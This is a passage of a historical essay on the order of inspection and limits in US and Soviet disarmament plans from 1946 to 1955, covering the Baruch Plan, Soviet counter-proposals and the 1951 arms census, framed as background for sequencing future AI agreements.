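# Inspection first or limits first: the staged disarmament plans of 1946 to 1962 and the sequencing of AI agreements

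## What the two sides disagreed about

Between 1946 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged plans for disarming in stages. The first plans dealt only with atomic weapons. From 1959 both governments said they sought general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing all national forces except those a country needs to keep order at home. None of the plans took effect. The two governments could not agree on when inspection, in which outsiders check a state's forces and factories, should begin. The Americans wanted inspection to be working before they gave anything up, and the Soviets wanted weapons to be given up before they opened their territory. Proposals that would combine disclosure about advanced AI with binding limits on it raise a similar question of order.

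### Why a disarming state wants proof, and what proof costs

A state that destroys its weapons gets weaker, and it is safer only if its rival destroys weapons too. It can't rely on the rival's promise, because a government that meant to cheat would make the same promise. Cheating also matters more as disarmament goes on. Ten hidden missiles hardly matter when two states have a thousand each, but they give one state a monopoly once both have declared that they own none.

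Governments learn a good deal about each other without inspection, through both open and secret means. Lawrence Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962) treated inspection as a supplement that makes this information more reliable and also makes it public. Finkelstein was vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foundation, and wrote during the negotiations. He argued from the Western side but often criticized Western arguments.

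Inspection can make the inspected state more vulnerable to attack. To verify a limit on long-range missiles, inspectors have to visit launching sites and count the missiles, so they learn where the missiles are. A government planning a surprise attack could use that information. Soviet delegates repeatedly accused the Americans of wanting inspection in order to find targets. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had a fair answer in the case of a nuclear test ban. He said that the visits the West proposed would cover at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in a year. The answer is weaker for limits on missiles, and Finkelstein conceded that some kinds of inspection would yield strategically important information.

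Inspectors in factories see industrial and commercial secrets as well as military ones, and Finkelstein doubted that even the United States would find this easy to accept. He thought the Soviet Union had more to lose, since its military strength depended more on secrecy. Rusk told the disarmament conference in Geneva in March 1962 that "secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible". Finkelstein agreed, and concluded that disarmament would never begin if it had to wait until someone reconciled closed societies with open inspection. The practical task was to find first steps small enough to postpone that conflict.

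### The two slogans

The editor's foreword to Finkelstein's study reduces the disagreement to two slogans. The Soviet slogan was "no more control than there is disarmament", and the Western one was "no more disarmament than there is control". Diplomats used "control" to mean inspection and supervision together.

The Soviet slogan required, in effect, that control never exceed disarmament, and the Western slogan that disarmament never exceed control. Both conditions could be met if control and disarmament stayed level, but the two sides had no agreed way to measure one against the other. Much of the argument was therefore about how much inspection a given cut required. If 30 per cent of a missile force was to be scrapped, a Soviet negotiator could say that it was enough to watch the scrapping, while an American would say that the other 70 per cent had to be checked too.

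The two positions go back to June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international body own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after an adequate control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegation submitted a draft convention, reprinted in full in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), a Moscow collection of official texts. The convention required the parties to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and, within six months, to pass laws to punish violators, but it did not provide for inspectors.

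### What inspection is for

Finkelstein distinguishes three functions of inspection. It detects violations, so that the injured state can respond. It deters them, since a government that expects to be caught, and expects others to respond, has less to gain from cheating. And it reassures the parties that everyone is keeping to the agreement.

Detecting a violation means identifying an event as well as recording it. On a seismograph, an underground nuclear explosion looks much like many earthquakes, so somebody still has to establish what the instruments recorded. Ambiguous signals also weaken deterrence, because a would-be violator knows that a government will not take a dangerous step in response to one.

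Reassurance gets less attention than the other two functions, but Finkelstein thought it just as necessary. An honest state benefits from showing that it is honest, and it should know better than any outside agency how to do so. He therefore wanted the inspected state to be able to present its own evidence, so that the burden of proof did not fall entirely on the inspectors. Reassurance can also break down without any cheating, because the other side starts to worry if regular reports stop, whatever the reason.

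How much inspection is enough depends on which of these functions one cares about. No serious participant expected a perfect system. Seymour Melman, who edited the American study *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), wrote that flawless reliability was unattainable and that a workable agreement did not require it. Finkelstein describes a choice between a wide-meshed net, which catches only violations large enough to upset the military balance, and a fine-meshed one, which catches nearly every breach. The wide mesh intrudes less, and it may protect both sides well enough while they still hold large forces, because a small violation then changes little.

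It does less to reassure, however. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would cheat if it could, and Finkelstein thought that this belief, right or wrong, might prevent Washington from accepting any agreement that left more than very small openings for evasion. He also saw nothing in the negotiating record to suggest that Moscow would accept looser inspection any more readily than strict inspection, so asking for less inspection may not be enough to get agreement.

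### Destroyed arms and retained arms

Suppose a state declares that it owns 100 missiles, agrees to cut them by 30 per cent, and burns 30 in front of foreign witnesses. The witnesses can confirm that 30 were destroyed, but they cannot tell how many are left. The state has 70 left if its declaration was true, but 170 if it owned 200 and hid half of them.

If a rival owned 100 missiles, declared them all and also burned 30, it would believe the two states were level at 70 each. In fact, it would have 70 and the cheat would have 170. The cheat's advantage would have grown from 2:1 to about 2.4:1, even though each side destroyed the same number of missiles under equally good supervision.

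Retained arms are the weapons a state may still lawfully hold at a given point. According to Finkelstein, whether inspectors need to check them depends on what the state has promised. If it has promised only to destroy 30 missiles, inspectors need only witness the destruction, since it is permanent. If it has promised to cut its force by 30 per cent, they must verify the starting total and then the remainder. If it has promised to hold no more than 70 missiles, they need to verify only the remainder. If it has promised to stop making missiles, they must visit factories repeatedly and have some way of finding undeclared ones.

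A total ban is simpler in one respect, because finding a single missile anywhere proves a violation, while finding one under a ceiling of 70 does not.

The American plan of April 1962 relied heavily on percentage cuts and ceilings. Stevenson (1962) circulated its text at the United Nations in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*. In the first stage, a block of measures to be completed within three years, the major powers would cut their main armaments by 30 per cent. They would place the surplus weapons in depots and destroy them under the supervision of a new International Disarmament Organization, which would also provide assurance that retained armaments stayed within the agreed levels.

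Soviet delegates agreed to let inspectors supervise the destruction of arms but objected to letting them check the arms that remained. They said they welcomed control over disarmament, but they denounced control over armaments as legalized espionage. They argued that inspectors could go anywhere once disarmament was complete, because states would then have nothing left to hide.

Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably dispute the American logic about percentages and ceilings. The logic is sound, but it does not resolve the Soviet complaint, because inspectors who visit to check whether there are 70 missiles or 170 may also learn where the 70 are.

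### Two labels and their limits

The United States wanted inspection agreed and working before a state gave up weapons or accepted limits, a position that can be called verification-first. The Soviet Union's position can be called limits-first, because it wanted prohibitions or reductions to come first and inspection to grow only as disarmament proceeded. These labels are useful for 1946 but only rough for 1962, because by then both governments accepted some inspection from the first day.

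In September 1961 the two sides issued a joint statement of principles, reprinted in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977), that called for strict international control over all disarmament measures "from beginning to end". The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962, which Potyarkin and Kortunov also reprint, used the same phrase. Under that draft, the International Disarmament Organization would start work as soon as disarmament began.

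The Americans had moved as well. Their outline of April 1962 did not demand full inspection at the outset. In the text that Stevenson circulated, the extent of inspection at each step depended on how much disarmament was under way and on the risk from possible violations, and inspectors might not reach every part of a country until the end of the third and last stage. This comes close to the Soviet slogan. The two sides still disagreed mainly about what the inspectors could look at in the meantime, and above all about whether they could check retained arms. The Americans had failed to get that last point into the joint statement and had put it in a separate letter.

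The Western powers did not insist on inspectors in every case either. Hedley Bull (1962), in *Is International Inspection Necessary?*, found two exceptions to their otherwise constant demand. In the autumn of 1961 the United States and Britain offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere without a right of inspection. A second offer, still open when Bull wrote in November 1962, extended the same terms to tests in outer space and under water.

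It is also unclear how much of the deadlock was about inspection. Finkelstein cites Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and disarmament campaigner, who held that in 1952, and again from 1954 to 1957, the parties disagreed about the size and kind of the reductions. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American historian of the talks, suspected that the Soviet Union prolonged such disagreements to avoid facing the problem of inspection.

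Finkelstein adds the opposite possibility, that a government unwilling to disclose which weapons it could spare may prefer to quarrel about inspection, which is more abstract and reveals less. He thought it would not be too surprising if the archives one day showed that both governments had done this at times. If so, a compromise on inspection alone would not have produced a treaty in those years.

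### The plans in order

- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents the American plan for international ownership or management of dangerous atomic activities.
- 19 June 1946: The Soviet Union proposes a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all stocks within three months.
- 11 June 1947: The Soviet Union adds a proposal for an international commission with its own inspectors to visit atomic plants.
- 25 September 1948: The Soviet Union proposes that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their forces by one-third within a year, together with a ban on atomic weapons.
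- 1952: The United States proposes that states disclose their forces and armaments in stages, with verification. A telegram of 11 June from Hickerson, a State Department official, lists a "disclosure and verification system" among the chief components of a disarmament programme.
- 10 May 1955: A new Soviet plan concedes that a state could make atomic weapons in secret, beyond the reach of inspectors.
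- 21 July 1955: President Eisenhower proposes "Open Skies", under which the two powers would photograph each other's territory from the air.
- 18 September 1959: The Soviet Union proposes general and complete disarmament in three stages over four years.
- 20 September 1961: The two governments issue their joint statement of principles.
- 25 September 1961: The United States presents its own programme for general and complete disarmament.
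- 15 March 1962: The Soviet Union submits a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, the disarmament conference that had just opened in Geneva.
- 18 April 1962: The United States submits its outline of a treaty to the same committee.
- 21 September 1962: Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, offers to let each of the two powers keep a small agreed number of missiles until the end of the second stage.

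## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal, 1946 to 1948

Other people devised most of the plan that Baruch presented in June 1946. In January the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to a group of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. The other members were three company executives and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The group largely followed Oppenheimer's lead. Its study, finished in March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

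### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started with, a treaty outlawing atomic bombs and enforced by inspectors. Atomic power and atomic bombs require the same ore and much the same plants. If governments may mine the ore and run the plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who visits a plant sees a lawful activity and has to work out whether anyone is diverting the product.

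To catch diversion, inspectors would have to check every step from the mine to the weapon. The report gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. Inspectors would have to question people of any rank and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. They also expected the inspectors' presence to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Each inquiry would call the host government's good faith into question, and sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

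The consultants also thought that inspectors would fall behind the science. An agency that only polices others does no research of its own, so its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Rivalry between governments made the problem worse, because a government that suspects its neighbour of secret work has a reason to start its own. A treaty that left dangerous plants in national hands would therefore keep giving governments a reason to cheat.

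They proposed taking those plants out of national control. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, own the stocks of bomb material and run the plants that made it. Governments and companies would keep the harmless activities, such as work with radioactive tracers and small research reactors. This would simplify inspection. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so an inspector who found anyone else running one would have found a violation, whatever the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

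The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that whoever controlled uranium controlled the means of making a bomb. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

International ownership did not remove the need to search for hidden plants. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, told colleagues in August 1946 that it would not be difficult to conceal any of the American production processes inside a large industrial plant. The Authority's main protection against such concealment was its control of the ore. Ownership therefore reduced the amount of inspection needed, but it required every country to let foreigners survey its territory for uranium at the very start.

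### What Baruch changed

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had served several presidents, and he did not want to be bound by a study the government had already published. After some months of argument, he largely adopted it as his own. His one major change concerned enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*. Acheson's committee and its consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

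Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), centred on punishment. He wanted fixed penalties for possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. He opposed the veto because he thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for debate.

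The Soviet Union had made the veto a main condition of joining the United Nations only a year before. Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalled that Moscow found the clause especially distasteful. The clause also seems unlikely to have achieved much. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would in practice have meant war, and whatever the voting rules, other governments would have had to decide whether to fight.

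### The stages in order

Baruch said that control would have to come in "successive stages", but he did not number or date them. His speech implies roughly this order:

1. During the negotiations, the United States discloses enough for other governments to understand its proposals.
2. Governments ratify a treaty that creates the Authority, and the United States gives it the further information it needs to begin.
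3. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
4. The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States yields control of its own as each stage requires.
5. When an adequate control system is working and penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and completes the transfer of its production know-how.

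The consultants had fixed only the start of this sequence, insisting that control of raw materials come first because nothing else would work without it. They left the timing of most other steps to diplomats, reasoning that the order might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They noted that American bombs and plants would stay on American soil during the transition. Their text was published, so Soviet readers could see the statement that the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down.

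Nobody had settled three questions about the fifth step: what counted as an adequate control system, who would judge that one was working, and when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee had left the last question open on purpose, explaining in its covering letter that the plan did not require the Americans to stop either when they proposed it or when the international agency began work. Baruch had promised only that existing bombs would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty", which could mean destroying them or giving them to someone else.

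The American delegation had not answered these questions in private either. On 22 August 1946 it met the American officers assigned to the Military Staff Committee, which advises the Security Council on military matters. According to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner observed that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to believe it had. John Hancock, one of Baruch's aides, admitted that the delegation had not settled whether there should be any bombs at all.

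The officers and diplomats then discussed the options. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for a United Nations force. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's aides, thought other countries would refuse. He suggested that the United States hold the bombs first, that a United Nations force hold them next, and that they be destroyed last. General Lemnitzer worried that if the international body had no bombs, any nation that secretly built some would gain a great deal. Another participant answered that a world without bombs would have more warning, because a violator would have to build one first.

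They also discussed who would certify that the conditions for disposal had been met. General Ridgway thought the United States should give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. Hancock replied that Washington could not expect to decide this alone. Kenney proposed giving the job to the Military Staff Committee. That committee reported to the Security Council, so the arrangement had the merit of "retaining the veto", in this case over the surrender of American bombs. Eberstadt liked the idea, although the delegation was publicly demanding an end to the veto on punishment.

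Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. The consultants had written that the American monopoly would change profoundly within five to twenty years in any case. By these estimates, the United States might have finished giving up its advantage around the time it expected to lose it.

### Gromyko's convention

Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate to the Atomic Energy Commission, replied to Baruch on 19 June with the draft convention that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. It committed its parties never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would have three months to destroy their stocks, including unfinished weapons, and six months to pass national laws punishing violations. The convention had no expiry date, and any state could join. It would take effect only after all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, so neither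 deadline could start without American consent.

Under national penalty laws, each government would police itself. Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), called this "the very opposite of international inspection" and said that it amounted to one-sided American disarmament. But Gromyko told a closed committee meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report of 31 July 1946. The veto would still apply there, however. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace. According to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered the Soviet case by listing earlier bans that had failed, including the one on poisoning wells.

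Goldschmidt put the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen in mid-1948. The American government later declassified higher figures of nine and fifty. Goldschmidt argued that with so few bombs, the United States could not have hidden a significant number from a treaty. This may be too optimistic, because outsiders did not know the total, and even two or three hidden bombs would be significant against a rival that had none.

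Each proposal would have left one side exposed during the transition. If the Soviet convention had taken effect on 1 January 1947, the United States would have had no bombs by April. The first Soviet reactor, which had started up on Christmas Eve 1946, could have kept running because the convention banned weapons but not reactors, and no foreigner would have had the right to check what happened to its plutonium. If the Authority had instead begun work on 1 January 1947, it would have taken control of Soviet uranium first, halting the Soviet bomb project early. American bombs would have been among the last things given up in a transition that Groves estimated would run until at least 1952.

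### How Moscow came to ask for control

In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet government added international control to its proposals. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary on cables from Stalin's personal files, gives some idea of how this happened. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification.

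Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov put a four-point disarmament proposal to the General Assembly that made a ban on atomic weapons the most urgent task but did not include international control. He denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly and warned that other countries might acquire atomic bombs too.

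On 7 November, Molotov (1946) reported to Stalin in *Cable No. 198* that the American delegate and press were attacking the Soviet proposals for this omission. He suggested adding a fifth point calling for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin (1946) agreed two days later. He wanted separate systems for ordinary arms and atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent. He also told Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused its veto.

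On 26 November, Molotov sent Stalin the final wording in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (Molotov, 1946), and Stalin approved it the next day (Stalin, 1946). According to the archive's summary, Stalin added that Soviet delegates should not draw attention to the temporary nature of the control over ordinary arms.

The Wilson Center's commentary links Stalin's support for control to Skobeltsyn's letter because one followed so soon after the other. Molotov justified the fifth point to Stalin by citing the American attacks, which Skobeltsyn's warning would have led him to expect. The letter probably made the change easier to accept, and the public criticism prompted it. Either way, the argument for the change was that the old position looked bad, which is weak evidence of a new willingness to admit inspectors.

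The new wording also kept control inside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had its veto. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home on 8 December that a drafting committee had spent its time discussing what "within the framework of the Security Council" meant. Andrei Vyshinsky, for the Soviet Union, kept repeating that the control commissions would follow rules drawn up by the Council. Six days later the Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that contained most of the language Molotov wanted. The governments had all voted for control and inspection, but they still disagreed about who would be in charge of them.

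### The vote of December 1946

Baruch insisted on a decision from the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and his principles went into the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). A covering note in the report records that the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft. The Commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (The Department of Energy's history gives the date as 31 December.) The Soviet delegation objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

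Baruch resigned a few days after the vote. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The vote had little practical effect, since the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Early in 1947 a Soviet speaker told the Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly of atomic energy production, and that no country could keep such a monopoly for long. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March.

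### The Soviet control plan of 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a more detailed plan. An International Control Commission would employ its own inspectors, who would periodically visit mines and atomic plants, check the accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and investigate suspected violations. Each country would keep control of its own mines and plants. Gromyko ruled out continuous inspection, arguing that it would turn into supervision and management. For enforcement, the commission could make recommendations to the Security Council.

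Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day. He thought the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty, and that this was worth serious study. He described the Soviet offer as a trade in which the Americans would raise their curtain of nuclear secrecy and the Russians would raise the Iron Curtain far enough for periodic visits.

The difficulty was that the Soviet Union wanted the ban on atomic weapons signed and in force before anyone concluded the convention that would create the inspectors. This was still a limits-first plan, though with far more inspection at the end than the Soviet plan of 1946.

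The Western delegations gave the scheme only a few meetings. They spent most of 1947 working out the details of Baruch's proposals, which had become the majority plan. Under it the international agency would own uranium as soon as it was mined, set quotas for mining and production, and search anywhere in the world for hidden activity. After long argument, the delegates decided that the agency should not own ore still in the ground. Goldschmidt later conceded that the Americans never considered putting the plan into effect without the Soviet Union and knew that the work was unrealistic.

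On 5 April 1948 the Commission rejected the Soviet scheme by nine votes to two. Experts from Canada, China, France and Britain, including Goldschmidt, had drafted the reasons. They said that periodic inspection could neither prevent a government from diverting material nor detect secret plants, and that the scheme had no means of prompt enforcement. They added that the Soviet Union would not set up "even such a feeble scheme" until every atomic weapon was gone. They thought no nation would renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that others could not make them.

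Goldschmidt later found that last argument ironic, because by February 1986, 127 countries had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on the kind of periodic inspection he had helped to reject. The comparison is a little unfair to his younger self, since those countries had promised not to acquire weapons, while the treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep theirs. In 1948 the Soviet Union was asking the only nuclear power to give up its whole stock and rely on the same kind of inspection.

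In May 1948 the Commission reported that it was deadlocked and that further talks at its level would serve no purpose. That month the Danish physicist Niels Bohr finished a memorandum for the American secretary of state, in which he urged the countries that had pioneered atomic energy to take the initiative towards "openness on a mutual basis".

### The offer of simultaneity

The Soviet government then changed its position on sequencing. At the General Assembly in the autumn of 1948, Vyshinsky said that Moscow was prepared to let the ban on atomic weapons and the system of control take effect at the same time. He presented this as an effort to reach agreement. He complained that the majority plan postponed everything essential by making the elimination of the bomb depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions. He also accused the Americans of inconsistency, saying that they had insisted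 on inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, and had then called it useless without international ownership.

The accusation was effective but historically wrong. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected relying on inspection alone in March 1946, before the Soviet Union had proposed anything.

The majority refused the offer. It met their complaint that prohibition would come first, but they had raised others in April. Inspectors would still make periodic visits to government-owned plants, and any punishment would still have to pass the Security Council. The Western governments thought that starting the two conventions on the same day did not help if one of them set up a control system that would not work.

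There was also a practical difficulty, because two conventions can enter into force together but require actions that take different amounts of time. Under the Soviet text of 1946, stocks were to be destroyed within three months. An inspectorate has to hire and train staff, find the mines and plants, and establish how much material they have already produced. Since the Soviet commission would only inspect, it would have needed less time than the five years Groves allowed for the international owner, but it could hardly have been ready in three months. Conventions that took effect together might therefore have put prohibition first in practice. Negotiators could have dealt with this by tying the destruction of bombs to what inspectors had achieved, and Eberstadt's sequence of 1946 shows that at least one American had thought along such lines.

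Moscow's instructions were less flexible than the speech. Under a draft directive of November 1948, now in the Wilson Center's collection, Soviet delegates were to say that the production quotas in the majority plan were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

In a resolution that autumn, the UN General Assembly expressed "deep concern at the impasse" and asked the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada to consult. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

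### Could better staging have saved the plan?

The vagueness about American bombs gave Moscow a fair objection. Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the American Congress, gives some support to the idea that a firm timetable would have made a difference. Wu criticized American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical control plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. She also found that the Commission never reached a conclusion about the transition to international control.

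The records of the August 1946 meeting support the same reading. Hancock told the officers that the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Eberstadt opposed even thinking about an alternative plan, because people might suspect that the Americans had made the first one unacceptable on purpose. Groves wanted to be patient and open with the Russians whether or not they were likely to agree, so that the world would support the United States if they refused. These records do not prove bad faith, but they show that officials were preparing for the plan to fail when they had not yet set its most important date.

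The official historians at the Department of Energy doubt that there was much chance of agreement. They describe the proceedings as "a debate in name only", in which neither side showed any willingness to compromise. In a private conversation they cite from October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government was not interested in the Baruch proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. If he was right, an earlier date for the fifth step would not have persuaded them either.

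Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's commentary cautions against reading the cables as evidence that he or Molotov thought an agreement possible, or even wanted one. It argues that they needed a coherent alternative mainly to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly. It also quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and knew that Truman would not give up his.

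That second remark slightly supports the other side. If Stalin built the bomb partly because he was sure that the Americans would keep theirs, a firm American commitment might have weakened one of his reasons. But Gromyko did not suggest that it would have changed the decision, and Sobolev objected to outside control of any kind. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because Gromyko was looking back across four decades and Sobolev's words come from an American's account of one conversation.

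Goldschmidt argued that the West missed a modest opportunity when it did not take up the Soviet inspection plan. If it had, he thought, the two sides might have been far enough along by the time of the first Soviet test to agree on a different treaty, in which only they had bombs and each had a small number. He did not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also conceded that Moscow may have offered inspection because it was confident that the West would refuse the condition attached and that it would therefore never have to admit inspectors.

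A timetable could have answered the complaint that the United States might keep its bombs indefinitely, but not the Soviet objections to foreign ownership of Soviet mines and plants or to the loss of the veto. By the end of 1946, Stalin would also have had to agree to stop a programme that already had a working reactor. The evidence supports the view that the full Baruch Plan was beyond saving. It is less clear whether a smaller bargain of the kind Goldschmidt had in mind could have worked, because neither government proposed one.

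## From a staged arms census to Open Skies, 1951 to 1959

When the atomic talks stopped in November 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs, and within a year American troops were fighting in Korea. The Western powers made their next proposal during that war. It kept the majority plan for atomic energy, which had grown out of the Baruch Plan, but added a first step, a count of every country's weapons.

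### The arms census of 1951 and 1952

President Truman announced the plan in a broadcast of 7 November 1951, published by the Truman Library (1951). Every country with substantial military power would keep a continuing inventory of its forces and weapons, and foreign inspectors working under the United Nations would check it. Governments would negotiate reductions while the count went on and carry them out once they knew the facts. Truman argued that no responsible government could cut its defences without knowing how they would then compare with those of other countries.

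The count would start with the least vital information, and governments would finish each stage before they began the next. Shortly before the broadcast, Hickerson had sent the secretary of state an outline drafted by American and British officials (*Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*). The outline described disclosure as "a first and indispensable step". The early stages would cover the numbers of soldiers, reservists and armed police, and the types and amounts of their weapons, while atomic weapons would have separate stages. The outline also suggested that reductions might end with forces of no more than 1 per cent of a country's population, with a ceiling of one million men.

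On 5 April 1952 the United States gave the new UN Disarmament Commission a detailed version with five stages. In a letter that March, *The United States Atomic Energy Commission to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1952), the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission asked that the fourth stage cover the design and output of weapons plants, and the fifth the "location, numbers, and types" of the weapons themselves. It also urged that governments consider agreeing on international control of atomic energy before they entered the third stage. If that condition had been kept, the United States could have withheld its main atomic secrets until Moscow accepted a control plan it had been refusing since 1946.

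The plan put verification before limits, and its order of disclosure favoured the West. The early stages would have revealed the size of the Soviet army, which Moscow kept secret, while the United States would have disclosed its atomic bombs last.

Andrei Vyshinsky, now the Soviet foreign minister, ridiculed the proposed census. In the United Nations' *348th Plenary Meeting* (1951), the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo reported that Vyshinsky had said inventories were for candles and boots. Romulo replied that Vyshinsky had "no real objection to counting things, except the things that really count". Romulo thought the census favoured Moscow, which would learn about three rival powers while disclosing information only about itself. But the three already published much of what a census would show, so Moscow would probably have given up more than it gained.

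Podtserov cabled the Western draft resolution to Moscow (*Telegram, Podtserov to Cde. A.A. Gromyko*, 1951), where officials passed it to Stalin and seven colleagues. In December the Soviet leadership directed Vyshinsky to explain his vote against the draft by calling it an attempt to replace disarmament with "a proposal about collecting information about armaments" (*VKP(b) CC Politburo to Vyshinsky*, 1951, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The directive was secret, but it dealt with what to say in public, so it is only weak evidence of what the leadership privately feared. The day after the directive went out, Stalin (1951) ordered Soviet delegates to support an Egyptian proposal for a ban on atomic weapons and to make whatever concessions would get it passed.

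The Soviet counter-proposal called for an immediate ban on atomic weapons, with a control system to follow. The British delegate, Selwyn Lloyd, analysed it in the United Nations' *First Committee, 463rd Meeting* (1951). Lloyd said that Vyshinsky had rejected stages but that the Soviet plan had three: the General Assembly would declare the ban, a commission would draft a control treaty, and an inspectorate would then have to be set up. Until the inspectorate was in place, he said, the world would depend on governments' promises. Under the Soviet text, the commission had until 1 February 1952 to draft a treaty on matters that the United Nations had debated for five years.

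In January Vyshinsky returned to his 1948 offer, under which the ban and the controls would take effect together. Meyers's *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission*, a State Department briefing paper of November 1952, listed the limits on this offer. States would disclose only official figures, and inspectors would have no right to "interfere in the domestic affairs of states".

The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in the Western plan, but the two sides also disagreed about the reductions themselves. The Soviet Union still wanted each great power to cut its forces by one-third. Lloyd answered that a one-third cut from unknown levels would preserve Soviet superiority in conventional arms. Equal percentage cuts leave the ratio between two armies unchanged, so he was right if the Soviet army was larger, as Western governments believed.

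It is hard to tell how seriously Washington meant the plan. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, defended it as a serious proposal that the government would have to live with for a long time. He also said there was no chance of carrying out any disclosure without an armistice in Korea. By November, Meyers reported that the talks had produced little except propaganda benefits, though he thought these large enough to justify continuing.

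The consultants suggested two smaller experiments. Allen Dulles of the CIA proposed that each side open a single factory or arms installation to a neutral UN commission. The engineer Vannevar Bush proposed starting with a limit, a promise by the two governments not to test a hydrogen bomb, which Washington could check without sending inspectors to Soviet territory. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device that November.

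### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

Stalin died in March 1953, and in September 1954 Vyshinsky dropped the demand that atomic weapons be banned regardless of other measures. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate from a British and French plan that combined conventional and nuclear disarmament in stages. Talks resumed in a UN subcommittee made up of the Soviet Union, Britain, France, the United States and Canada. The Soviet Union briefly returned to its old demands in February 1955, then presented a new plan in March and a much more conciliatory one on 10 May.

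*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, describes that spring's differences. The last column of the table below gives its account of what changed in May.

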